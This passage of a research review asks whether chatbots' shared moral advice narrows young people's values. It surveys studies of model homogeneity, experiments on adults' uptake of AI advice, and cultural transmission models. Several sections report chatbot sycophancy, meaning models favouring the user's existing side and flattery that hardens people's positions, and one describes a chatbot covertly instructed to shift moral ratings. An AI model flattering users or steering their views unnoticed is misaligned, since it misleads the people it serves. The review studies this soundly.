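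### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

The best-known claim that different models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which is not a study of morals. It used 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as writing a metaphor about time. The researchers collected 50 answers per request from each of 25 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Qwen, and measured similarity in much the same way as Wu and Piper.

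Answers from a single model were very repetitive. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between its answers to the same request was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by rival companies in different countries, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases when writing an advertisement for phone cases.

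Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison is far too easy to beat. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will look alike even if they contain different ideas. The researchers therefore measured the similarity of pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs passed the 0.8 mark that the hivemind paper had used as its sign of convergence, depending on whether a language model or a clustering program sorted the ideas.

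Some of the effect remains under this test. In the data that Jiang and colleagues collected, about 61% of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8 even under a setting meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate for answers with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a new test on 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. The average similarity between answers from the same model was still about 0.8, so by this measure the newer models were no more varied than the older ones. Their answers became more varied when the researchers reworded the request.

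These comparisons lack a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and perhaps most would if asked. One version of the hivemind paper says that its unrelated pairs are "not a matched baseline". Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the requests, but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of what the paid participants submitted.

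How similar models appear depends on the choice of baseline, even when questions have right answers. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed 72 models' answers to about 14,000 exam questions. Earlier researchers had found that models agreed more often than their accuracy would predict. When Jo and colleagues accounted for some questions being harder than others, much of this excess agreement disappeared. The result also depended on which models they included. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, the similarity was almost invisible, because there were no other models to show what disagreement would look like.

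If five models all condemn kicking a dog, that is no sign of monoculture, because nearly everyone condemns it. To show that models are too much alike, researchers need to compare the models' answers with people's answers to the same questions.

### Verdicts and reasons

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,039 short essays by people, from 195 debates in *The New York Times*, with essays on the same questions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The human essays predate chatbots. For each debate, the newspaper invited several writers to respond to a single question, such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. The paper counts an essay's main argument as unique if no other essay from the same group, human or AI, made substantially the same argument in that debate. By this measure, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique,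 compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. On cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility, a view shared by two of the nine human writers.

Two features of the study probably make the gap look wider than it is. A newspaper that stages a debate has reason to choose contributors who will disagree. Kim and colleagues also sampled each model several times but kept only one representative argument from each, which leaves out any unusual arguments the model occasionally produced. A second comparison, limited to essays that shared a main argument, avoids most of this problem. In those essays, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

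The models were also more cautious. In debates with two clear sides, 76.1% of the human essays took a strong position, but only 63.4% of the AI essays did. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) found a similar preference for the middle when it added a compromise and a reframed option to dilemmas that originally had two choices. As an adviser, GPT-5 chose one of the added options about 80% of the time when people did, but it chose one of the original sides only half the time when people did. The uptake model implies that a shared habit of recommending compromise would still narrow a cohort's views.

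Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, measured verdicts and reasons on the same questions. They selected 500 short cases from an existing set of moral test questions. Three people judged each case, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. For some cases, people and models also picked their reasons from a fixed list of principles, which included harm, honesty, keeping promises and respect. The table shows how often two people, two of these models, or a person and a model gave the same answer. Where they could pick several principles, it shows the number both picked as a share of all those either picked. The last column also includes less capable models.

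| What they judged | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final verdict | 88% | 91% | – |
| Principles that make an act wrong | 42% | 69% | 35% |
| Principles that bear on an excuse | 27% | 48% | 24% |
| Why an excuse succeeds or fails | 63% | 77% | 54% |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair | 73% | 76% | 65% |

The models agreed with one another on verdicts only slightly more than people did, but they chose much more similar principles. They shared fewer principles with people than people shared with one another. The human figures are rough because all the human answers came from only five people, and a more diverse group would probably have agreed less. Choosing principles from a fixed list also hides differences that would appear if everyone explained themselves freely.

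*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) gives another sign that models share habits of reasoning. It compares the considerations that people and models raised about the same dilemmas. For every model, the points that only people raised were more often about consequences, harm or benefit, and the points that only the model raised were more often about practical wisdom or how to frame the situation. The researchers chose the 100 cases because people had raised many points in them that the models missed, so the result shows the direction of the difference better than its size.

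Together with Russo and colleagues' results, this is much stronger evidence that models narrow the range of moral reasons than that they narrow the range of verdicts. Students who learned from them might still disagree about whether to report a cheating friend but use fewer kinds of argument to defend either answer, a change that surveys recording only verdicts would not detect.

These studies also describe the models of 2025 better than the models children use now. The newest models named in them, such as GPT-5.5, came out in the first half of 2026, and many of the best comparisons with people used GPT-4o or models of similar age.

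### Why the models are alike

Providers train their models on largely the same public internet text, much of it in English. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* describes an opinion piece by Yalda Daryani and colleagues, who argue that models mostly reflect the outlook of Western, high-income, educated, liberal men. Two of those colleagues, Sourati and Dehghani, also wrote the article on homogenization discussed earlier, so the piece is not independent support for the wider worry. Models may also be trained on each other's output, because the web now contains a lot of AI-written text. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as one reason rival companies' models resemble each other, but they could not test it because providers keep their training data secret.

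Part of the narrowing probably happens after models have learned from their shared data, when providers train them on ratings. Shared data can't explain all of it, because a model that simply reproduced its training text would also reproduce the disagreements in it. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The provider then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer advice that stresses autonomy and 40% prefer advice that stresses loyalty. Advice that stresses autonomy then gets the higher score every time, so training can turn a modest majority into near unanimity. Providers usually limit how far this training can move a model, but it still pushes models towards the majority view.

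Several findings fit this explanation. Kim and colleagues gave pairs of human essays to two widely used reward models. One model scored the essay with the more common argument higher in 75% of debates, and the other did so in 67%. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models predict people's ratings less well when the raters disagree. According to Daryani and colleagues, hiring raters from many countries does not solve the problem, because companies train them all to apply the same Western standards.

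Users may want the typical answer too. In more than 2,100 comparisons, readers in Wu and Piper's study consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people, including people from their own country. If that preference is widespread, competition between providers will not make advice more varied, because a company that offered less typical answers would lose customers.

Models' moral advice is also similar because providers train them to follow long documents about how to behave, and these documents have much in common. For example, they ask for answers that are helpful, honest and unlikely to cause harm. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that clear rules make models' answers more alike. They checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules. All five failed to follow the rules in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios, compared with 5.1% of scenarios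 where the models disagreed sharply with one another. The researchers often traced these failures to rules that were contradictory or ambiguous. If clearer rules do make answers more alike, models could become more similar as providers clarify their rules, especially if they all do so in the same way.

#### Rules for children and rules made by governments

Children may hear more uniform advice than adults do, because providers apply extra rules to them. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles to its published rules directing its models to take more care with users aged 13 to 17 and encourage them to seek support offline. Laws also push companies toward similar rules. Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, take steps to keep sexually explicit images from users they know to be minors, and remind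 those users regularly to take a break.

So every provider has strong reasons to give teenagers much the same cautious answers about sex, drugs and self-harm. The effect on a cohort's moral views is less obvious, because a chatbot may tell teenagers to talk to their parents, and parents' views differ. A rule that makes chatbots' answers more alike could therefore lead to teenagers getting more varied advice overall. None of the studies above tested the settings that providers use for under-18s, which is a serious gap in the evidence.

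Government rules on content can make models more alike within a country and less alike between countries. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that threatens state power or national unity. These rules apply to all Chinese providers, but not to most of the American companies whose models dominate elsewhere.

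Research on everyday morality has so far found little difference between Chinese and American models. In Madur's scenarios, DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models generally agreed with the American ones far more than expected by chance, and Chen and colleagues found the same preference for growth in DeepSeek as in GPT-4o. But both studies used English and covered little about Chinese politics. Asking the models in Chinese whether it is ever right to disobey the state would be a much better test.

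A US executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order doesn't cover the models children use at home. However, companies often sell the government versions of the same models they offer everyone else, so they may find it simplest to meet one standard everywhere.

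## Whether talking to AI brings people's views closer together

Similar advice can narrow a cohort's moral views only if people take it up. Experiments with adults show that uptake is well above zero, even though many people say they don't want moral advice from a machine. The results are mixed on whether people's views end up closer together.

### How far advice moves moral judgments

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments with British adults on everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who would pay $300. Participants marked what the seller should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish choice to the generous one.

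In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice before answering. GPT-4o had written all of it, but half the advice was attributed to a philosopher with a doctorate. People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than people who read generous advice. The attribution made no significant difference to their answers, even though people rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT.

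In the second experiment, 490 people answered a dilemma, tried a chatbot, and then answered the same dilemma again after reading its advice. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be useless during the trial. When one person asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, it suggested interpretive dance and potted plants. People rated this chatbot far below the useful one, but when it later gave sensible advice about the dilemma, they followed it just as much. Selfish advice moved people by about 18 points whichever chatbot they had tried. Generous advice moved them less, perhaps because most already leaned toward the generous choice.

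The third experiment tested whether people were responding to the reasons in the advice. All 663 participants got selfish advice, with good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons. One absurd reason was that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, and in both cases people moved towards the selfish choice by about 8 points on average. Absurd reasons pushed people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice looks good enough and, if it does, defer to it.

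These shifts give a rough estimate of uptake. Before the advice, people who later saw good reasons or no reasons were on average about 75 points from the selfish end of the scale. If selfish advice counts as a view at exactly that end, a move of 8 points is an uptake of about 0.11. The 18-point shift in the second experiment would imply about twice that if people there started from a similar position. So the uptake model's value of 0.2 is reasonable for a single piece of advice, at least within minutes of hearing it. Some people may have moved only because they took being asked the same question twice as a hint that they should.

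How much people trust a chatbot is a poor guide to how much it changes their opinions. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that people had less trust in a chatbot that argued against them than in other chatbots, but changed their opinions more after talking to it.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, used a much harsher dilemma and also found that giving reasons made little difference. They asked 1,269 American adults whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. When ChatGPT argued for pushing the stranger, 70% thought pushing was right, and when ChatGPT argued against it, 27% did. When ChatGPT gave only a recommendation, the figures were 77% and 23%. Advice from an unnamed "moral advisor" had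 much the same effect. The researchers suggest that people accept advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma.

The advice in that study came from answers ChatGPT gave in December 2022, when it sometimes recommended sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes recommended against it. Advice this inconsistent would divide a cohort. ChatGPT had stopped taking a side on this dilemma by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

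#### Whether people take up the reasons too

If people accept an AI's verdict but ignore its reasons, the narrow range of reasons that models give may do less harm than it seems. A girl could take ChatGPT's advice to own up to a lie but still think of lying in the terms she learned at church. Neither Landes and colleagues nor Krügel and colleagues asked people to explain their final judgments, so their results don't show whether this happens. Two other experiments suggest that reasons sometimes matter.

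In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 18 dilemmas to 165 adults, most of whom heard other answers before giving their own. In 12 of the dilemmas, those answers went against what most people in Russia, where the researchers work, consider right. Some participants heard the answers from six people on a video call who were secretly working for the researchers. Others heard them from what they believed was an AI system, with or without a sentence or two of justification. The AI that gave reasons influenced people almost as much as the six humans did, and clearly more than the AI that gave only answers.

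The difference from the British and American results may come from how strange the advice was. Selling a laptop to the highest bidder needs no explanation, but people may need a reason before they accept an answer that most people around them would reject. The study was also fairly small, and its "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can change the principles people apply. They had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version argued from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and the other from consequences. The researchers used each person's pattern of answers to estimate separately how much weight that person gave to rules and to consequences.

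Each group moved towards the principles of its own chatbot. Just after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in the weight they gave to rules and by 0.98 in the weight they gave to consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe this as slight decay, but the difference over rules had shrunk by about two fifths and the difference over consequences by about a quarter. People also judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

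This experiment shows that chatbots with different principles can move groups' views further apart, but the effect on a whole cohort would be modest. If half a cohort used each chatbot, the spread of views on the importance of rules would at first be about 10% greater across the cohort than within each half, and only about 3% greater two weeks later. The researchers also made their chatbots differ far more than competing commercial products probably do.

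#### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found effects that lasted at least two weeks. Their 53 participants, mostly in their early twenties, came from the University of Hong Kong. They used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the acts with a persuasive chatbot and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

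For acts that people had rated below the midpoint, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the persuasive conversation and was 4.7 two weeks later. For acts rated above the midpoint, it fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of acts discussed in the neutral conversations hardly changed. People found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that they did not notice the attempt to influence them. Their views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently.

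The researchers instructed the chatbot to lower any rating above the midpoint and raise any rating below it, so the convergence was built into the experiment and doesn't prove that AI draws people towards the middle. An ordinary chatbot has no such instructions and usually leans towards what the user already thinks. Teng and colleagues show that a short conversation can change a moral judgment in either direction, but they don't show that everyday use does.

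The size of the changes is also uncertain. Only 26 people had follow-up ratings for acts they had first rated below the midpoint. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, because they are partly due to chance. The researchers report that this did not explain their results, but the ratings in their neutral condition started near the middle, where such movement would hardly show.

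### Two experiments that measured the range of views

Two large experiments from 2026 test more directly whether talking to AI brings people's views closer together, because they used ordinary chatbots and measured how far apart people's views ended up. Their results seem to contradict each other.

#### Opposite sides moved closer together

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30. In one task, people decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger. They first said whether they were leaning towards sending little or a lot. Some then decided straight away, while others discussed the task with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes before deciding.

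Without a conversation, people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices that averaged 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the AI reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Both sides moved by roughly the same amount. If everyone had heard the same advice, the reduction would correspond to an uptake of about 0.2.

When Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% wrongly predicted that the AI would drive people further apart. They predicted this because they expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, and it was. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the side the user already favoured, but people seem to have learned something from the other 38%. Views converged more in conversations where the AI raised more opposing points and more facts.

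A second version of the chatbot was instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning, which raised the share of supporting points to 77%. The convergence almost disappeared, but people on opposite sides did not move further apart than those who had no conversation. So sycophancy protects differences between people, as the uptake model implies, but ordinary chatbots were not sycophantic enough to protect them fully.

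Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and versions of GPT-5.6. All of them favoured the user's side, but models had not become more sycophantic since 2024. Participants also found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, so companies have little reason to make their products more flattering.

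Part of the measured convergence may come from the design of the tasks. Three of them offered only two options, so anyone who became less sure could move only towards the other side. When the researchers used people's certainty instead of their choices for those three tasks, the overall reduction in the gap fell to 0.13 standard deviations, which was still clearly different from zero.

Eight of the 30 tasks involved moral or social concerns. People divided money with a stranger, decided how much of a winner's prize to give to the loser, and decided how much society should pay to cure a disease that affects 100 people. Convergence in these tasks did not differ significantly from convergence in the others. This is the best available evidence that AI brings moral choices together, but most of these choices were about sums of money. Whether a friend deserves a second chance is less clear-cut,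 and facts from an AI are less likely to settle it. The researchers suggest that flattery may have a stronger effect on questions tied to people's identities.

People were also less interested in talking to the AI about the moral tasks than about the others. That would reduce the effect on a cohort's moral views, because fewer people would seek the AI's advice on moral questions.

#### Opinions on policy spread out

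*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied opinions on 65 policy proposals, such as ending the use of fossil fuels in electricity generation or giving every adult $1,000 a month. The 4,088 American participants rated proposals from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. A control group, made up of a quarter of the participants, talked about travel instead.

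The conversations lasted about ten minutes, and about 44% of the people who discussed the proposals said that their views had changed. Ratings moved by about one point on average, up or down. But the standard deviation of people's opinions rose by about 0.1, so opinions became slightly more spread out. Much of the movement must have cancelled out, so evidence that AI changes people's minds doesn't show that it makes them think alike.

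An increase of 0.1 on this scale equals one point on a scale of 0 to 100, and the AI may not have caused all of it. The rise from before to after the conversation was statistically significant, but the difference from the control group fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). If the AI had no effect, a difference at least that large would still appear about 7% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI widens the range of opinion, and better evidence that a short conversation doesn't narrow it by much.

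The researchers chose these proposals because earlier deliberative polls had covered them. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced information, discusses the issues in small groups and questions experts who disagree with one another. In those polls, the standard deviation fell by 0.13, and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points. Conversations with AI left the gap between the parties almost unchanged.

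So a structured discussion with other people narrowed opinion more than AI did. The comparison isn't exact, because the polls took place several years earlier and involved much more preparation. Even so, if teenagers ask ChatGPT about political arguments instead of discussing them with people who disagree, their generation's views could end up further apart than they otherwise would have.

The researchers found no reliable differences in how the six models affected people's opinions, even though people rated some models as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. Together with the similarity of the models' moral reasoning, this suggests that dividing children among today's providers would not preserve much variety in their views. But the experiment might have missed small differences because it split participants among six models and twelve topics.

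### How both results can be true

Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the averages of two groups, while Hewitt and colleagues measured the spread of everyone's opinions. The gap between groups can shrink without the overall spread shrinking. If half the people in the first experiment leaned each way, the gap of 1.03 standard deviations accounts for about 26% of the variance in their choices, and variation among people who leaned the same way accounts for the other 74%. If the AI reduced the gap by a fifth and changed nothing else, the overall spread would fall by only about 5%. An increase of 6% or 7% in the spread within each group would cancel this out.

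The questions were also very different. Many of the 30 tasks were new to participants and involved a calculation, and seven had an objectively correct answer. AI made people more accurate on those seven, so answers converged partly because people learned. Policy questions leave people more room to keep their own views. But familiarity can't fully explain the difference, because half of the policy topics were about how chatbots should behave, and opinions on those spread out about as much as opinions on taxes and energy.

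#### When some people listen more than others

Another explanation is that people differ in how much of the advice they accept. In the simple model, everyone accepts the same amount, so shared advice always brings people closer together. If some people accept the advice and others ignore it, the advice also creates a new difference between the two groups.

Let *w* vary from person to person, without any connection to their initial views. If the advice lies a distance *D* from the group's average view, the new variance is

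E[(1 − *w*)²] × (old variance) + Var(*w*) × *D*²

where E[ ] means the average over everyone in the group and Var(*w*) is the variance of uptake. The first term is the narrowing from the simple model. The second is the new difference between people who listened and people who didn't, which grows rapidly as the advice moves away from the average view.

Suppose half the people have an uptake of 0 and half have 0.4, so the average is still 0.2. The average of (1 − *w*)² is then 0.68, and the variance of *w* is 0.04. With an initial spread of 20 and advice 40 points from the average view, the new variance is 0.68 × 400 + 0.04 × 1,600 = 336, and the spread falls to 18.3. If the advice is 60 points away, the variance is 416 and the spread rises to 20.4. On a scale of 0 to 100, a gap that large requires the group to lean strongly one way and the AI the other, for example with an average view of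 30 and advice of 90.

Opinions spread out more easily if uptake is all or nothing, so the table also includes the case where one person in five adopts the AI's view completely and the rest ignore it. Every row has an average uptake of 0.2 and an initial spread of 20.

| Who takes up the advice | Advice at the average | 20 points away | 40 points away | 60 points away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with *w* = 0.2 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
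| Half with *w* = 0.4, half not at all | 16.5 | 17.0 | 18.3 | 20.4 |
| One in five completely, the rest not at all | 17.9 | 19.6 | 24.0 | 29.9 |

In the last row, advice only 23 points from the average is enough to widen the spread. The policy experiment may have been between the last two rows, since fewer than half the people who discussed the proposals said their views had changed. That would fit a small rise in the standard deviation, but Hewitt and colleagues did not test this explanation.

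A larger standard deviation does not always mean more variety. In the last row of the table, a fifth of the group ends up with exactly the same view. If those people disagreed before, the group's entropy may fall even though its standard deviation has grown.

#### When people listen to what they already believe

Uptake may also depend on a person's initial view, which the formula leaves out. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues in which 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two little-known historical events, a general strike and a student protest. The researchers had GPT-4o write some of the accounts with a liberal or conservative slant. The liberal accounts shifted the views of readers of every political persuasion, but the conservative ones mainly shifted the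 views of readers who were already conservative.

Advice that only sympathetic people accept can push two sides apart. Suppose one group's average view is 30, another's is 70, and the AI's view is 90. If only the second group listens and moves a fifth of the way toward the AI's view, its average rises to 74 and the gap grows from 40 to 44. A system that moved everyone, as the liberal accounts did, would narrow the gap.

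In the same experiment, views also shifted slightly when the AI had no instructions to take a side. People who read GPT-4o's neutral accounts averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale of political views, where 5 is extremely liberal, compared with 3.47 for those who read Wikipedia's. These averages don't show whether readers' views became more alike, but they suggest that even help with a history essay could shift a pupil's views a little.

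Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains their result, though they did not measure how sycophantic the conversations were. Conlon and Schwardmann's results make it doubtful that sycophancy alone could push opinions further apart, since even their more flattering chatbot only cancelled the convergence.

Flattery may have worse effects in personal disputes. Sparks (2026), in *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That's Bad for Students*, reports a *Science* study that found flattering chatbots can make people more certain of their own side, less open to other points of view and more reluctant to make up after an argument. Two friends who each consult such a chatbot after a quarrel could end up further apart than before. Their difference of opinion would survive, but each would be less able to learn from it.

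People can also become more certain as their views converge. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, even in tasks without a correct answer. A group whose members agree more and are also more certain may find it harder to notice a shared mistake than a group whose members only agree more.

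### What is known about children

All or almost all of the participants in each of these experiments were adults, and they had only one session each with the AI. No published experiment appears to have measured how AI advice changes children's moral views, let alone whether it brings them closer together. The effect could differ in both size and direction in children, whose views may be less firm. Children may also know less about a chatbot's habits, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI less than weekly converged less. The researchers think this may be because frequent users have learned to allow for flattery.

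Years of use could also have effects that one session does not. Children might form a general outlook from advice on many separate quarrels, or they might learn to ignore an adviser that always recommends the same thing. The lasting effect could therefore be much larger or much smaller than the uptake of 0.2 after a three-minute conversation.

Experiments on conformity provide indirect evidence about children. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as another, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors in about a third of these trials. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated the test with three small humanoid robots in place of the actors.

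The 60 adults in the study followed human actors but not robots. The 43 children, aged seven to nine, made more mistakes when the robots gave wrong answers than when they did the task alone. About 74% of those mistakes matched the robots' answer, whereas random mistakes would have matched about half the time. The children did no worse than usual when the robots were right, so the robots had not simply distracted them.

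This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The robots gave scripted answers about the lengths of lines and couldn't hold a conversation. No children in the study heard wrong answers from other children, so it can't show whether robots influence a child more than classmates do. Later work has also weakened the contrast in its title, since adults do follow AI advice on harder questions, where they can't see the answer themselves.

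In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) had 22 secondary school students solve a geometry problem with a robot that defended a wrong solution. Although every student had produced evidence for the correct solution during the task, 14 ended up agreeing with the robot, three immediately and eleven after a debate. Students who used conversational AI more often may have resisted less, but the researchers present this only as a hypothesis for larger studies.

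Students should be hard for an AI to persuade in mathematics, because they can check the answer. They can't check moral answers in the same way, which might make teenagers more likely to give in. But teenagers often care far more about fairness among their friends than about a geometry problem, and they may defend those views harder. The experiment had too few students and no comparison group, so it can't be used to estimate how often students adopt an AI's answers, even in mathematics.

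Other people influence children's moral judgments from an early age. In *The influence of observers on children's conformity in moral judgment behavior*, Lee and Song (2024) showed three-year-olds pictures of kind behaviour and asked whether it was acceptable. The children then heard a group of informants give strange opinions about it. They were more likely to go along with the group when somebody else was watching, which suggests that they conformed partly to make a good impression.

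Experiments on group pressure may overstate how much a child alone with a chatbot would adopt its views, because no group is watching. The pressure could return if several classmates asked the same model about the same quarrel and came to school with the same verdict.

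## How far a shared education narrows a generation's values, and for how long

In the chatbot experiments, researchers rechecked people's views after two weeks at most. A childhood lasts far longer, and parents, friends and teachers influence the child throughout. How much of an AI tutor's influence would last into adulthood depends on how values pass between generations. Theory offers some predictions about this, and two governments came close to testing them when they rewrote what schools taught.

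### Parents, peers and a single teacher

In their 1981 book *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman adapted the mathematics of genetics to ideas and customs. They distinguished three routes, which *Vertical and horizontal transmission* defines. People learn from their parents in vertical transmission, from other members of the older generation, such as teachers, in oblique transmission, and from their own generation in horizontal transmission. Culture changes faster through peers than through parents, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman also considered how many pupils each teacher has. A parent teaches a few children, but in one-to-many transmission a famous preacher or an AI model can teach millions.

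Suppose 30% of the adults in a country think it is wrong to eat meat. If each child copies one parent, about 30% of the next generation will think so too. In a cohort of 100,000, chance would typically move the figure by less than 0.2 percentage points. If every child copies the same teacher instead, the whole next generation will hold the same view, and the figure will be either 0% or 100%.

In a milder case, one child in five copies the teacher and the rest copy a parent. If the teacher sees nothing wrong with meat, the share of objectors falls from 30% to 24%, and with similar teachers it falls to about 19% and then 15% in the next two generations. If the teacher objects to meat, the share rises to 44%. Entropy then rises from 0.88 to 0.99, because the teacher has promoted a minority view, and falls only later, once the objectors are a growing majority. A shared teacher with unusual views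 can therefore add variety for a generation or two. But language models mostly appeal to values that are already common, so AI tutors are probably more like the first teacher, who holds the majority view.

Later mathematical work qualifies the claim that one-to-many teaching produces fast change. If people are equally willing to copy any view, new views need not replace old ones more often in the long run with one-to-many teaching. A single teacher's new view spreads faster, but this is offset because one teacher comes up with new views much less often than thousands of pupils do. One-to-many teaching does tend to speed up change when people are reluctant to copy the new view. A shared adviser could therefore establish views that would have died out if they had to spread from person to person.

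Parents can narrow a cohort's views too. If children averaged the views of their two parents, and people chose partners without regard to their views, the variance would halve in each generation. A spread of 20 would fall to about 14, a larger drop than with a shared AI adviser and an uptake of 0.2. Values have not narrowed this way, partly because couples tend to resemble each other. *Vertical and horizontal cultural transmission* includes this pattern in its simulations. Children also differ from their parents' average because of temperament, friends, books and luck.

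If partners' views have a correlation of 0.5, the averages of each couple's views have a variance of 300. If individual differences add another 100 in each generation, the total variance stays at 400 and the spread at 20. So a cohort's range of views depends on new differences as well as on what it inherits.

### When parents push back

In the examples so far, parents do nothing about the teacher. In a model by the economists Bisin and Verdier (2001), parents choose how hard to work at passing on their values. They want their children to share their views, but would rather not spend more effort than they need to. The more effort they make, the more likely the child is to adopt their view directly. If they fail, the child copies somebody from the population at random. Parents whose view is common can make less effort than parents in a minority, because the person their child copies is more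 likely to share their view.

Suppose 20% of the population holds a minority view, and parents pass on their own view with a probability equal to half the share of people who hold the other view. Minority parents then succeed 40% of the time and majority parents 10%. The remaining children adopt the view of a random member of the population. A minority child ends up with the minority view with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, and a majority child with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The minority's share of the next generation is 0.2 × 0.52 + 0.8 × 0.18, or about 25%, and it keeps growing until the two groups are equal.

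The groups need not end up the same size. In the version in Cetemen's lecture slides, a group's long-run share of the population equals its share of the two groups' combined concern about the difference. If majority parents care three times as much as minority parents, the minority settles at 25%. Both groups survive whether or not their parents care equally, but if each group's effort were fixed, the group that tried harder would eventually take over. Bisin and Verdier's *Beyond the Melting Pot* (2000) extends the argument to marriage, predicting that minorities will also search harder for partners of their own faith or ethnicity.

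Suppose we add an AI tutor that always supports the majority view to this example. A fifth of the children whose parents fail to pass on their view follow the tutor, and the rest copy somebody at random. If all parents kept succeeding 25% of the time, the minority would shrink by 15% in each generation and eventually disappear. If parents adjust their effort to the new risk, the minority settles at about a third of the population instead of a half. With these numbers, it then disappears only if at least half of the children whose parents fail follow the tutor.

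This protection depends on parents knowing what their children hear. The French survey described earlier found that some parents don't know their children use AI regularly. A father who doesn't know that his daughter asks ChatGPT about forgiveness has no reason to talk to her more about forgiveness. Parents may also be consulting the same system.

Parents will also defend only the views they care about. Bisin, Topa and Verdier (2008), in *Cultural transmission, socialization and the population dynamics of multiple-trait distributions*, extended the model to many groups and found that a population with only one group is generally unstable. The groups that survive tend to be the less tolerant ones, whose parents mind most if their children adopt another group's values. The more the groups differ in tolerance, the fewer survive. A strict religious community would therefore be more likely to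 survive than a group with a mild but unusual opinion about how much we owe to strangers.

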